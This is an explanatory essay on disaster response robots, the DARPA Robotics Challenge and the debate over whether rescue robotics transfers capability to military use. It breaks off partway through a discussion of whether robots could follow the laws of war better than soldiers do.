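# Disaster Response Robots and the Transfer of Capability to the Military

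## Rescue robots, bomb disposal robots and the DARPA Robotics Challenge

A disaster response robot is meant to work where people would be at grave risk, such as in a collapsed building, a fire or a damaged reactor. Engineers built robots for the clean-up after the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents, and others went into the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001. Their purpose has changed little. *RoboCupRescue Rules 2025F* (2025), the RoboCupRescue Robot League's rules for a yearly contest between research teams, describes it as letting emergency responders do extremely hazardous work from a safer distance.

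Soldiers, like rescuers, would rather do dangerous work from a distance, whether that means looking round a corner or dealing with a roadside bomb. The robots that serve the two groups have long shared parts, software, funders and engineers. People disagree about what this overlap means. Some think that rescue programmes prepare robots for war. Others see a robot as a general tool and think that only its use matters. A third group thinks that civilian technology reaches weapons slowly and adds little when it gets there. All three groups have to account for the DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC), a competition for disaster response robots that the US Department of Defense's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), ran from 2012 to 2015.

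### The machines

A bomb disposal robot, or EOD (explosive ordnance disposal) robot, is usually a small tracked vehicle with cameras and a jointed arm. A technician uses it by remote control to inspect a suspicious object and then move it, cut it open or place a charge beside it. Armies and police bomb squads are the main buyers. The PackBot and the TALON, two American models light enough for soldiers to carry, began as reconnaissance robots, according to *Robot to the rescue* (2013) by Gill Pratt, the DARPA official who ran the Robotics Challenge.

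Some nuclear robots inspect, carrying cameras and radiation meters into rooms that people cannot enter, or can enter only for minutes. Others cut, lift and pack radioactive material, often with an arm on a rail or a tracked base. Plant operators buy them, as do the agencies and contractors that dismantle old reactors. Radiation damages electronics, so a robot that works well in a field may not last in a reactor building. In 2011 DARPA estimated that ordinary field robots would run in one for at least several hours, except very close to the fuel. Pratt wrote that their cameras would probably fill with "snow" before the computers failed, which would give the operator a crude warning.

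Stairs, ladders and doorways are designed for people, and robots with two or four legs can reach places that wheeled robots cannot. A humanoid robot also has arms and roughly human proportions, so in principle it can use the tools and vehicles already at the scene. Industrial companies now buy four-legged robots to inspect their sites, and universities, police forces and armies buy them too. About ten years ago, most customers were governments and laboratories. According to Pratt, the robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge cost up to several million dollars each.

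A robot that travels over land with nobody aboard is an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), whether or not it is armed and whether or not someone is steering it.

### Five layers of a robot

A robot can usefully be divided into five layers. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors et al., 2018) describes one robot, Momaro, in enough detail to show all five. The team built Momaro at the University of Bonn for the DRC, where it came fourth.

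| Layer | What it covers | In Momaro |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Body, motors, battery, onboard computer | 58 kg; four legs ending in steerable wheels; 1.5 to 2 hours on a battery |
| Movement control | Software that turns a wanted motion into commands for each joint | Calculates joint angles for a hand or foot position, checks that the limbs will not hit each other, drives the motors |
| Navigation | Sensing the surroundings, mapping them, choosing a path | A spinning laser scanner builds a 3D map, and software plans footsteps from it |
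| Payload | What the robot carries to do its job | Two arms with four-fingered hands, and a camera in each hand |
| Team | The people who build, repair and run it | A university group, with several operators sharing the controls |

The layers overlap somewhat, since one camera can serve both navigation and payload, but each transfers between fields differently. A technician can take an arm off a chassis and mount something else there. A weapon counts as a payload in this scheme. Engineers can easily copy a walking controller, but its settings fit the weight and motors of one robot, so they have to retune it for the next. A mapping program depends less on the robot's body. Know-how moves when people change jobs.

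### Who moves the robot and who picks the target

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot's movements from a distance. Momaro's operator wore a virtual reality headset and held a tracker in each hand, and the robot's hands followed their movements. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (2023) describes a later teleoperation contest, in which four teams completed all ten tasks and the Bonn team won the $5 million first prize.

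In supervised autonomy, a person sets the task and can step in, but the robot carries it out by itself. DARPA used the example of opening a door to explain how this differs from teleoperation. A teleoperator tells the robot which motions to make and where to put its limbs, whereas a supervisor says "Open the door" and the robot finds the handle, works out how hard to push and moves its limbs accordingly. Tasks can be smaller, such as a single step up a ladder, one of Pratt's examples. Supervised autonomy gives the operator less to think about, which is the reason the RoboCupRescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue Rules 2026D* (2026) gives for testing autonomy. It also lets the robot keep working when the radio link is poor.

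An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The definition does not cover walking, driving or opening doors, so a robot can gain a great deal of autonomy in movement without gaining any in choosing targets. For example, an armed tracked vehicle might drive itself to a street corner, steer round the rubble on the way, and stop. If a soldier then looks through its camera, picks a target and fires, the vehicle is not an autonomous weapon system, even though it moves autonomously.

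A weapon can also be autonomous without being able to move. Defense One's *Will DARPA’s Disaster Robots Ever Go to War?* counts anti-tank mines among the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon already uses. A mine goes off with no human decision at that moment, though one can argue about whether it "selects" anything. Pratt relied on the same distinction between mobility and lethal autonomy when he wrote that the DRC robots were neither lethal nor autonomous, and he pointed to a November 2012 Defense Department directive that regulates autonomy in weapons.

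The two kinds of autonomy are connected, though. Software that recognises a valve in a camera image is closely related to software that recognises a person, and an operator who no longer has to steer can focus more on finding targets.

### Dual use, transfer, spin-off and spin-on

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, though some authors extend the term to any beneficial technology that can also do harm. The narrower definition easily fits most rescue robotics. In DARPA's current Triage Challenge, robots look for casualties, classify their injuries (open, closed, burn, amputation) and rank them for evacuation (DARPA, 2026), which is useful both after an earthquake and on a battlefield. Pratt called the DRC itself dual-use, and wrote that DARPA had tried to be honest about this with teams that were uneasy about taking Defense Department money.

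Dual use describes what a technology could do, whereas capability transfer happens when hardware, software, knowledge or people move from one field of use to another, so that the second can do something sooner or more cheaply. If an army would have had the same robot at the same time and price without the rescue programme, nothing has transferred, however alike the two machines look.

Spin-off is the transfer of technology from military to civilian use. DARPA held driverless vehicle races between 2004 and 2007 to help protect supply convoys from roadside bombs, and car makers then drew on them for driver assistance. Spin-on is the transfer of technology from civilian to military use, as when soldiers attach grenades to hobby drones. The same machine can go through both, one after the other.

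### Fukushima and DARPA's reasons

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The next day, Pratt recounts, a team of workers went into the dark reactor buildings to vent hydrogen by hand. They made some progress but had to turn back when their dosimeters reached the emergency limit. Over the following days hydrogen built up and exploded in three reactor buildings.

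Companies with DARPA funding sent robots, including PackBots, TALONs and a small reconnaissance drone, the Honeywell T-Hawk. But weeks passed before the plant's staff had learned to operate them. By then the robots could survey the damage and measure radiation, but the hours in which someone might have limited the accident had passed. Even a prompt arrival might not have been enough, since Pratt wanted the next generation to be able to change their surroundings as well as take readings.

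DARPA launched the DRC in response, officially because of the Defense Department's own role in disaster relief. The department's strategic plan tells the armed forces to carry out humanitarian and disaster relief operations, and some disasters, according to DARPA's *Innovation in Human-supervised Robotic Technology*, are too dangerous for human helpers to deal with in time. The slides of a talk by Pratt (2014), *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, list relief as one of the department's ten primary missions. They also give two reasons that are more tactical: everyone understands and appreciates disaster relief, and a challenge on that theme lets the "best and brightest" take part from anywhere in the world. So many foreign universities would probably not have entered a contest in urban combat.

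DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) gives disaster response as the programme's purpose and lists the Army, the Marines and Special Forces as its expected users, a detail that the public pages leave out. It names no fire brigades. This does not prove a hidden combat purpose, because armies also carry out relief work.

### Money, schedule and tasks

The DRC cost DARPA around $95 million according to Defense One, or $96.6 million according to Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015). The single budget line in the 2014 document covers only about half of that, $48 million for fiscal years 2013 to 2015. Prizes came to $3.5 million. Teams received much more in development funding. Pratt's slides show about $1.8 million each for seven teams that were building their own robots, and up to $375,000 each for eleven teams that wrote software.

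The programme started in October 2012 and had three rounds. The Virtual Robotics Challenge of June 2013 took place entirely in simulation. Software teams guided a standard simulated robot as it drove a vehicle, crossed rough ground and connected a fire hose. DARPA paid to adapt the simulator, and other researchers could use it afterwards. More than 100 teams and individuals had signed up. The best performers merged into seven teams, which then worked with a real humanoid robot, Atlas, that Boston Dynamics had developed with DARPA funding.

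Sixteen teams brought physical robots to the Trials on 20 and 21 December 2013 at a motor racing track in Homestead, Florida. Each robot had half an hour for each of eight separate tasks, and had a power cord and a safety line to catch it if it fell. Each team could score up to 32 points. Pratt had said he would be thrilled if one team got half of them, and four did. The Japanese company SCHAFT came first with 27, then left the competition after Google bought it.

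The Finals, on 5 and 6 June 2015 in Pomona, California, were a good deal harder. DARPA took away the cords and the safety lines and gave each robot one hour for the whole course. If a robot fell and could not get up, its team could carry it back to the start at a cost of ten minutes. The eight tasks were these:

1. Drive a utility vehicle along a short course.
2. Get out of the vehicle.
3. Open a door and go through it.
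4. Turn a valve through a full circle.
5. Pick up a power drill and cut a hole in a sheet of drywall.
6. Do a surprise task, which was a lever on one day and moving a plug between sockets on the other.
7. Get across a field of debris.
8. Climb a flight of stairs.

Most of the tasks in the DARPA Robotics Challenge were based on what might have helped in the first days at Fukushima. But Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Defense One that the course's terrain was "benign", with flat ground and surroundings that the teams knew fairly well in advance.

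### The broken radio link

DARPA also deliberately degraded the radio link to the robots. At Fukushima, thick concrete and radiation shielding had made it hard to communicate with robots, and Pratt called communication the most important aspect of the competition. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) describes how the link at the Trials alternated every minute between 1 megabit per second with a delay of 50 milliseconds each way and 100 kilobits per second with a delay of 500 milliseconds each way. This degradation was mild, but it hurt the teams more than anyone had expected.

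For the Finals, DARPA hired IWL, which makes network test equipment, to degrade communications between the robots and their operators. IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* describes the setup. The operators sat in garages about a quarter of a mile from the course. One link stayed open throughout and carried commands and basic readings at 9,600 bits per second, roughly the speed of an early 1990s modem. A second link carried video and 3D scans from robot to operator at 300 megabits per second. Once the robot was through the door, this second link cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time and came back for exactly one second between blackouts. Teams did not know the timing in advance. The blackouts got shorter as the run went on and stopped after 45 minutes.

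The fast link carried as much data in one second as the slow link could carry in more than eight and a half hours. So an operator inside the building got a good look at the scene now and then, and had a poor view of it the rest of the time.

Teams found several ways around this. Some fitted a complete scan into a third of a second and sent three every second, hoping that one would get through. Others sent small probe signals and told the robot to transmit once a probe arrived. The Bonn team put a computer at the far end of the link to keep resending the robot's latest data, so that it could get through whenever the link opened. Momaro sent one packet a second over the slow link, containing a thumbnail image of 160 by 120 pixels, the positions of its joints, and up to 125 points tracing the outline of its hand and nearby objects. This was enough for a person to guide a grasp.

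### The results

Team KAIST, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, won the $2 million first prize. Its robot, DRC-Hubo, completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won $1 million with an Atlas robot it had named Running Man, which completed all eight in 50:26. Carnegie Mellon University's team, Tartan Rescue, won $500,000 with its robot CHIMP, which finished in 55:15. KAIST relied little on DARPA funding. It had scored only 8 points at the Trials, and in mid-2014 it was the only finalist not receiving money from the agency.

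Twenty-three teams took part in the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, though some sources give 24 or 25. Twenty-five teams qualified, but two of them, Intelligent Pioneer and NEDO-Hydra, do not appear in DARPA's final standings. Pellerin (2015), in the Defense Department news report *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, also gives 23, with twelve teams from the United States and eleven from abroad. KAIST (2015) reported that it had placed first among 24 teams, and Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) also counted 24 robots. *Robot System of DRC-HUBO+ and Control Strategy of Team KAIST*, the winning team's technical paper, gives 25.

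Nineteen of the 23 teams scored at least one point, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015), and ten scored more than half the available points. The public remembered the falls. Robots fell at the door, in the doorway and getting out of the car, and Running Man toppled while waving to the crowd after its last task. Only CHIMP got back up by itself. These failures are more than a decade old and are a poor guide to today's machines. Robohub reported that humanoid robots played their first eleven-a-side football match in 2026.

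Of the top five robots, only IHMC's relied entirely on two legs. The others also had wheels or tracks, and DRC-Hubo could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees. Jun Ho Oh, who led the KAIST team, told IEEE Spectrum that walking on two legs was still too unstable: "One single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic."

DARPA had interrupted the radio link to push teams towards autonomy, but it is less clear how far that worked. IWL's staff, watching the traffic, thought that the more successful robots used the least data, and inferred that they had more autonomy. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and Momaro does not fit it well. The Bonn team sent as much data over the link as it could and let a person steer the robot's hands, and it finished seven tasks in 34 minutes, about 14 minutes faster than the next team with seven points. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis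 of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, compared how teams divided the work with how they performed, and found that a good balance between the abilities of operator and robot went with better results. With so few teams, that correlation is suggestive at most. Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018), in *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals*, worked from the teams' own reports of what had gone wrong. Their main advice was that the most cost-effective way to get more out of the robots was to reduce operator errors, for example by giving operators more practice.

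## The view that rescue programmes prepare robots for war

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who first proposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 1988, went to the Homestead speedway in December 2013 to warn people about the robots that most of the crowd had come to cheer for. In The Verge's *Should a robot decide when to kill?*, he said soldiers would not get killed if robots could take their place in urban combat, and "that's ultimately why DARPA is funding this stuff". He told Gizmodo that robot soldiers were "clearly the long-term goal here", along with robots for other dull, dirty and dangerous jobs.

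Gubrud may have been the only dissenter at the track, but some strategists, roboticists and scholars of humanitarian technology share his suspicion. Between them they give four reasons: a defence agency pays for the work; the tasks are the same as in urban fighting; the rescue label wins over members of the public and researchers who would balk at weapons; and ideas and working habits, as well as machines, pass from one field to the other.

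These reasons can support two different conclusions. Gubrud concludes that DARPA talks about disaster response but wants robot soldiers. The other conclusion is that rescue programmes make fighting robots easier to build, whatever anyone intended, so someone can accept it while rejecting Gubrud's.

### A defence agency pays

Peter Singer, a strategist and author of the military robotics book *Wired for War*, thinks people should remember that the D in DARPA stands for Defense. In WVTF's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame*, he recalled a researcher who was building a baseball-playing robot on a Navy contract and thought the work had nothing to do with war. Singer doubted that the Navy was interested in baseball and suggested that tracking and intercepting a fly ball might have something in common with tracking and intercepting a missile.

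DARPA's director at the time, Arati Prabhakar, did not dispute the premise. She told The Verge that DARPA was part of the Defense Department and made its investments because it expected them to matter for national security. The Register (2014) reported that even teams that funded themselves had to license their technology to DARPA on fair and reasonable terms.

The premise is true, but Gubrud's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Disaster relief is part of the Defense Department's work, so a defence agency can want a relief robot simply for relief. Prabhakar's remark would also apply to every other project that DARPA funds, including the ARPANET, which became the Internet. Pratt cites the ARPANET as a case where the public gained a great deal and bomb-making terrorists gained something too. If defence funding can lead to almost any result, it is weak evidence of one programme's purpose.

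DARPA has also been quite open when it wanted something for soldiers. In 2011 and 2012 it helped to run UAVForge, a contest in which hobbyists designed small drones. According to Boucher's *Domesticating the Drone* (2014), a DARPA representative described the aim as "a capability of military relevance". The drone had to fit in a soldier's rucksack, evade surveillance, perch at an observation point and send back live pictures. Since DARPA was willing to ask hobbyists for a spy drone, it had less need to disguise a military robot as a rescue robot, although the foreign universities it wanted for the DRC were probably more sensitive about military work.

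Singer's complaint is easier to defend because it is more modest. He accuses researchers of kidding themselves when they say that work on something other than a weapon has nothing to do with war, and he can be right even if DARPA was sincere about Fukushima. Officials more or less agreed with him. They acknowledged that the robots might one day serve as soldiers, according to Roll Call's *Military Robotics Competition Raises Questions on War Applications*, which summarised reporting by The Washington Post. Pratt accepted that some DRC technology might end up in lethal systems, but added that the same was true of robots for factories or for helping the elderly. That comparison is fair only if the DRC's skills are no closer to combat than a factory robot's.

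### Doors, stairs and a broken radio link

Illah Nourbakhsh, one of the few academic roboticists who take no military funding, thinks rescue programmes prepare robots for war. He told WVTF that a robot that can drive an ordinary car, climb a ladder and work a jackhammer can also handle an AK-47 and the controls of conventional military machines. Soldiers searching a block of flats face the same doors and stairs as firefighters, and enemy jamming can cut a radio link just as thick concrete can. Defense One reported that most of the finalists had qualified on an urban obstacle course that resembled parts of Iraq and Afghanistan. According to The Verge, DARPA expected such robots to one day defuse roadside bombs and survey dangerous areas, as well as help after disasters.

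All of this is decent evidence of what the robots could eventually do, but poor evidence of what DARPA wanted, because the same tasks suit several customers. Pratt wrote that DARPA chose the tasks after consulting first responders and other disaster experts. The original list included closing an industrial valve and connecting a fire hose to a standpipe, which would be odd tasks to choose for infantry. A robot that looks after people at home would also need to handle doors and stairs. The Week's *Killer robots* reported that one speaker at the competition thought home care would be the best market for these robots, since the military market was small and the disaster market even smaller.

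Organisers can also tell very different stories about the same course. Boucher describes a round of the International Aerial Robotics Competition in which small aircraft had to get through an obstacle course and retrieve an object. The organisers presented this as a covert raid in which the aircraft had to enter a terrorist compound, find a particular office and swap a USB stick for a dummy. A story about a collapsed hospital could have involved nearly the same flying. A rescue story therefore does not limit where a skill can be used, but a course's resemblance to combat does not show why someone paid for it either.

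Ronald Arkin's remark at the Finals that the terrain was "benign" counts against this view. The ground was flat, teams could program for it in advance, and nobody was shooting at the robots, so the conditions were not much like combat. Defense One judged robots like Atlas and CHIMP ill-suited to Afghanistan's hills, where split-second reactions matter, and thought they could be more than a decade away from combat. Arkin also doubted that the armed forces wanted "a Terminator" and thought they wanted a system that worked under human supervision.

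Arkin has worked extensively with Pentagon agencies and thinks robots might one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers do, but his description of the course is fair. It was a good answer to anyone who thought in 2015 that the finalists were nearly ready to fight, but it is a weaker answer to Nourbakhsh, who is concerned with what happens once the robots work. Developers take away aids such as a flat floor and an advance map as their machines improve. DARPA itself removed the cords and safety lines for the Finals.

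Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and artificial intelligence at Sheffield University and a prominent critic of killer robots, raised a different doubt, telling Army Technology that he did not think a humanoid design would be a good strategy for the time being. If he was right, an army would get little from the DRC's work on legs and balance. It might still want the methods for working through a broken radio link, which are useful for robots of any shape.

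The likeness to combat is a particularly weak basis for the fear that most campaigners have, which is of robots that pick their own targets. The shared tasks give more reason to worry about armed robots under human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, wants a ban on autonomous weapon systems. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, a member of the coalition, objected in The Week to machines having the power to decide who lives and dies. Nothing in the DRC gave a robot that choice. Nourbakhsh sees a connection because he thinks DARPA is pushing roboticists towards machines that make complex decisions quickly and independently. But his own example is a drone that compares faces with a kill list, and no DRC task required a robot to recognise a face.

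### What the rescue label does

Doug Stephen, a software engineer on the IHMC team, told The Verge that "no one wants to hear that they're building a weapon," though he admitted that absolutely anything can be weaponised. A rescue competition lets people who don't want to build weapons take part with a clear conscience. Alexander Leonessa of Virginia Tech, which led one of the DRC teams, told Defense One that he was not interested in developing robots for military objectives.

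Two founders of SCHAFT, the Japanese team that won the Trials, were researchers at the University of Tokyo. According to IEEE Spectrum, the two, Urata and Nakanishi, left the university because they could not accept money from a military agency while working there. After Google bought the company, SCHAFT turned down DARPA's funding but at first stayed in the contest, as IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals* reported. Some observers had speculated that Google did not want ties with the US military. Refusing the money would not have kept the technology out of DARPA's reach, because the licence condition also covered self-funded teams.

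The rescue theme probably helped to recruit Urata and Nakanishi, but nobody has shown that they would have refused a contest with a military theme. If DARPA told its more sensitive teams plainly that the technology was dual-use, as Pratt says, those teams were not deceived, though critics may dislike their choice to take part.

Drones provide better documentary evidence of the label's effect on the public. Philip Boucher, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, followed the Commission's plans to open European airspace to civilian drones. At a hearing in 2009, experts said that military sales alone could not pay back the high cost of developing unmanned aircraft, so a civilian market would help to cover it. A later conference agreed to include military representatives in the group planning the next steps, so that the group would address the dual nature of drones from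 the start. In June 2013, the European RPAS Steering Group (RPAS stands for remotely piloted aviation systems) published a roadmap in which it complained that citizens saw drones as "killing machines" and proposed to "Give to the citizens a different vision." The drone community was to stress humanitarian operations and testing the air for toxins.

So the planners welcomed the military benefits among themselves and then advised talking about something else in public. Boucher objects that people cannot judge a technology responsibly if its promoters play down one of their reasons for developing it. He also thinks that the approach can backfire. The industry's attempts to avoid the word "drone" mostly drew articles mocking it for doing so. Boucher does not argue that drones are bad, or that search and rescue is a pretence.

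News coverage of civilians killed in drone strikes irritated drone makers. Sandvik, Jumbert and Lohne (2018), in *Drones for Good?*, argue that the industry lobbied for humanitarian uses mainly to rebrand its product. They call humanitarian drones a supply-driven field, in which manufacturers often have a drone and then look for a problem it could solve. Sandvik and Jumbert (2016), in *The Good Drone*, suggest that defenders of drone warfare then borrowed the image of the life-saving drone to make war seem more human.

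The label can be both good for business and accurate. Small drones surveyed damage after Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, and the manufacturers' motives do not make those surveys less useful. According to The Cipher Brief, many aid agencies kept away from drones despite the label because of the drones' association with military power, particularly the American war on terror.

The remaining criticism is about consent. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes a "moral halo" around life-saving technology, so that anyone who questions the technology seems to be questioning the rescue. He separates public acceptance, which is whether people will put up with a technology, from public legitimacy, which is whether its promoters can justify it to everyone it affects, including those who object. A technology presented as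 a rescue tool can easily gain acceptance without legitimacy. DARPA did better here than the European drone planners, since Pratt conceded the possible lethal uses in a magazine article that anyone could read. But DARPA named the programme's expected military users only in a budget document, which few people would read.

### Concepts and routines

Looking only for armed rescue robots may miss other kinds of transfer. Longo, a researcher at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, studies human-swarm teaming, in which people supervise groups of drones that coordinate by following simple local rules. He argues that algorithms, datasets, expertise, purchasing models, standards, organisational routines and ideas of what counts as responsible action can pass between rescue, policing, border control and war. A system that identifies vulnerable people might later be used to identify "suspicious" ones,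 or easy targets. Maps made after a disaster might become valuable to security services. A "vulnerability assessment" means something different when applied to flood victims than to enemy forces, but it could use much the same method.

Longo also explains how a routine can take hold. If a screen shows certain alerts first, operators get used to dealing with those first, their organisation writes the habit into its procedures, and trainers teach it to newcomers. The designer's choice becomes the normal way to work. An army that later adopted the same system could take over the procedures and training along with the software, which would save it time even if it replaced every drone.

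He describes movement in both directions between military and civilian use. Talk of urban emergency can justify domestic police adopting armed drones and other coercive technology that armies have tried out in exceptional conditions. In the other direction, a flood-mapping system might support border surveillance, or a category that rescuers use might become a sign of a security threat. In this way, civilian innovation makes military capability cheaper and politically easier to acquire.

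Longo wrote his study for STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that develops swarm technology for both military and first-responder operations. The project's full title names both uses, so it is not a clear case of transfer in either direction. Among other questions, Longo asks developers whether the same software should locate both "victims" and "enemy forces", and how they will keep the two categories apart. He also asks which adversary justifies protection against jamming, and whether such an adversary exists in civilian settings. The jamming question is useful well beyond swarms, because answering it requires a reason for including a feature that only one of the users needs, and a list of shared tasks cannot supply that reason.

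As evidence of a pathway from rescue to war, though, this is the least tested of the four arguments. Longo says his examples are possible developments to watch, not predictions. His study reviews other people's work and does not measure how often such transfers happen. The argument also risks counting too much as transfer, because two organisations can share a phrase without either gaining any capability from it.

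Scholars of humanitarian drones have mostly studied transfer from military use to relief work. In *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone*, Sandvik and Lohne (2014) call the humanitarian drone a "war dividend" and examine how military ideas about surgical precision, targeting and distance may shape aid work that uses drones. The phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous" is a small example. Sandvik and colleagues point out that in military use it covers surveillance, targeted killing and carrying cargo, while in aid work it covers crisis mapping, search and rescue, and delivering supplies.

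The same scholars describe how this can affect people who have nothing to do with weapons. In 2013, the United Nations mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo became the first peacekeeping mission to acquire drones. Aid organisations around Goma objected that the drones blurred the line between military and humanitarian action, and that residents, who had heard too little about why the drones were there, assumed a military purpose. This confusion harmed the aid workers without benefiting the armed forces.

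## The view that robots are general tools and only their use matters

Gill Pratt never denied that an army might one day use what the DRC produced, but he thought the same was true of nearly every robot and so was no reason to object to the DRC's. Symons, in *Wanted*, quotes him telling a conference of roboticists in 2013 that "with dual use being everywhere, it really doesn't matter." On this view, a robot that can open doors is like a van. Hospitals and armies both buy vans, and if someone fills one with explosives, the police look for the driver, not the manufacturer. The rules should therefore bind the user, who decides whether to do harm.

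### One robot, many buyers

Pratt is right that the same machine can suit different customers. DSIAC's *Room mapping technologies and methodologies*, a survey from a US defence information centre, lists a small tracked robot called the FirstLook for disaster response, search and rescue, inspection, bomb disposal and target acquisition. At DARPA's workshop after the DRC Finals, a NASA engineer looked forward to robots that would prepare housing on Mars, while a Homeland Security official talked about border control and about devices inside the body that might keep crash victims alive.

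In an interview, *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge*, Thielman (2015) reminded Pratt of his earlier remark that science is neutral and asked how DARPA came to choose robots rather than, say, mutated anthrax. Pratt answered that advances in robotics can apply everywhere, and that robots for dull work come from the same technology as robots for dangerous work. He compared a technology's move between civilian and military use to a civilian vaccine that turns out to protect soldiers abroad.

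The vaccine comparison is too favorable, because nobody can use a vaccine as a weapon. It shows that a civilian technology can help soldiers without harming anyone, but not that this is always so. Pratt's comparisons between rescue robots and other civilian robots are stronger. At the 2013 conference he said that a health-care robot needs more autonomy than a disaster response robot. He also wrote that the DRC's methods of remote supervision would suit surgical robots sooner than remotely operated military aircraft. He is probably right about autonomy, since a robot that tidies a kitchen encounters far more unfamiliar objects than one that turns a valve. However, a disaster response robot may have to cross rubble with a failing radio link, which a kitchen robot does not.

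Ronald Arkin agrees that military use is more or less unavoidable but thinks this makes roboticists more responsible. In a talk at the same conference called "How NOT to Build a Terminator", he told colleagues who might want to build one to "Keep doing what you are doing", because they were already making the components. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he argues that if robotics research is significant and openly published, someone will eventually put it into a military system, and that refusing Defense Department money does not prevent this. The only alternative he sees is to give up robotics research altogether, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed, and he rejects that. In *Military Robotics and the Robotics Community's Responsibility* (2011), he asks roboticists to acknowledge "their complicity" and to help decide how armies may use the results, so he does not hold the user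 alone responsible.

### Lives saved

The simplest argument for military robots is that they save lives. A bomb disposal robot approaches the bomb in place of a technician, so if the bomb explodes, the army loses a machine. The robot protects local residents as well as soldiers. A robot that could drag a wounded soldier out of gunfire would spare the medic the same risk. Arkin, in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, lists taking soldiers off the most dangerous missions among the main reasons for using robots in war. Pratt also points to the difficulty of supplying troops. He told Thielman that supporting one American soldier overseas costs between $750,000 and $1 million, partly because it is so hard to get supplies through dangerous areas.

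Some soldiers have apparently become so attached to their bomb disposal robots that it offsets part of the safety benefit. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) cites a Washington Post report that soldiers often see the robots as comrades, and that some would risk their lives to rescue one. That is hardly a reason to send a person to the bomb instead. Sharkey wants to prohibit robots that choose human targets, not bomb disposal robots.

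### Who pays for rescue robots

Robin Murphy, a longtime roboticist at Texas A&M University, has taken robots to disasters since the attacks of 11 September 2001. In slides for an industry event, Murphy (2010) reported that only one fire rescue team in the United States, a state team in New Jersey, had its own rescue robots. None of the 28 teams that work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did. She called using the robots "an ethical imperative" and warned that they would not succeed if they had to rely on the "invisible hand of capitalism".

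Murphy described a chicken-and-egg problem. Companies don't design robots for collapsed buildings because few agencies buy them, and agencies hold off because the robots are imperfect and a better one always seems close. Little had changed by the time she spoke to Demaitre (2021) for *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*. She called the public-safety market "low-volume, low-profit, and high-risk", with no central buyer. A ground robot cost at least $100,000 to $150,000, whereas a drone that did everything rescuers needed cost $1,000 to $3,000. Few consumers want tracked robots. Murphy attributed the price difference to hobbyists and people who wanted to shoot video, who had paid for the development of small drones (Adams, 2021, *What technology can and can't do to aid first responders in Surfside*).

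Donaldson reports in *Professor Robin Murphy* that the ground robots used at disasters are usually military donations. According to Emergency Management's *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, rescuers also benefited when manufacturers shrank bomb squad robots for military operations and when they developed small drones mainly for military buyers. If defence agencies stopped funding robots, rescue teams would have fewer of them.

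But Murphy's experience also shows the limits of relying on military robots. She told Donaldson that the military robots available at the World Trade Center were too big for the rubble, where rescuers used only shoebox-sized or snake-like machines. A company representative similarly told the Miami Herald (2021) that the PackBot had mainly searched buildings around the edge of the site. Murphy told Demaitre that DARPA's contests were great but did not address the right questions for search and rescue, because a mostly intact reactor building is very different from a collapsed one.

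Public money from outside defence can also create a market. The US Department of Justice certified bomb squad robots and set aside enough for every squad in the country to buy one. Manufacturers responded by making smaller robots and taking more interest in how people would operate them. In 2010 Murphy estimated that doing something similar for more than 30 FEMA and state rescue teams would cost $20 million to $50 million, roughly a fifth to a half of what DARPA later spent on the DRC. The small market is a good argument for public funding, but it supports defence funding only while no other agency is willing to pay.

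### What a halt would cost

In the summer of 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others signed a letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. In Defense One's *Here's What The Military's Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of*, Pratt said discussion was fine but this was the wrong time to refuse to work on the technology. He said people first needed to learn what was possible, and added, "We can make a choice not to use what we develop". He thought robots might prevent some lethal errors, for example by deciding when not to shoot.

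The civilian benefits of robotics could be enormous. Pratt had written that driverless cars, which drew on DARPA's earlier races, could begin to reduce the roughly 1.3 million road deaths a year worldwide, and he expected robots to help in hospitals, on farms and in the homes of old people. Hardly anyone wants to stop robotics, though, which is what these benefits argue against. The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted to ban one kind of weapon. A ban might discourage some research, such as work on recognising people in images, but it would not affect most of these civilian uses. It would, however, lose any protection that autonomous weapons could offer civilians, which Arkin thinks could be considerable.

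### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He begins with how soldiers behave, citing a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said that they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

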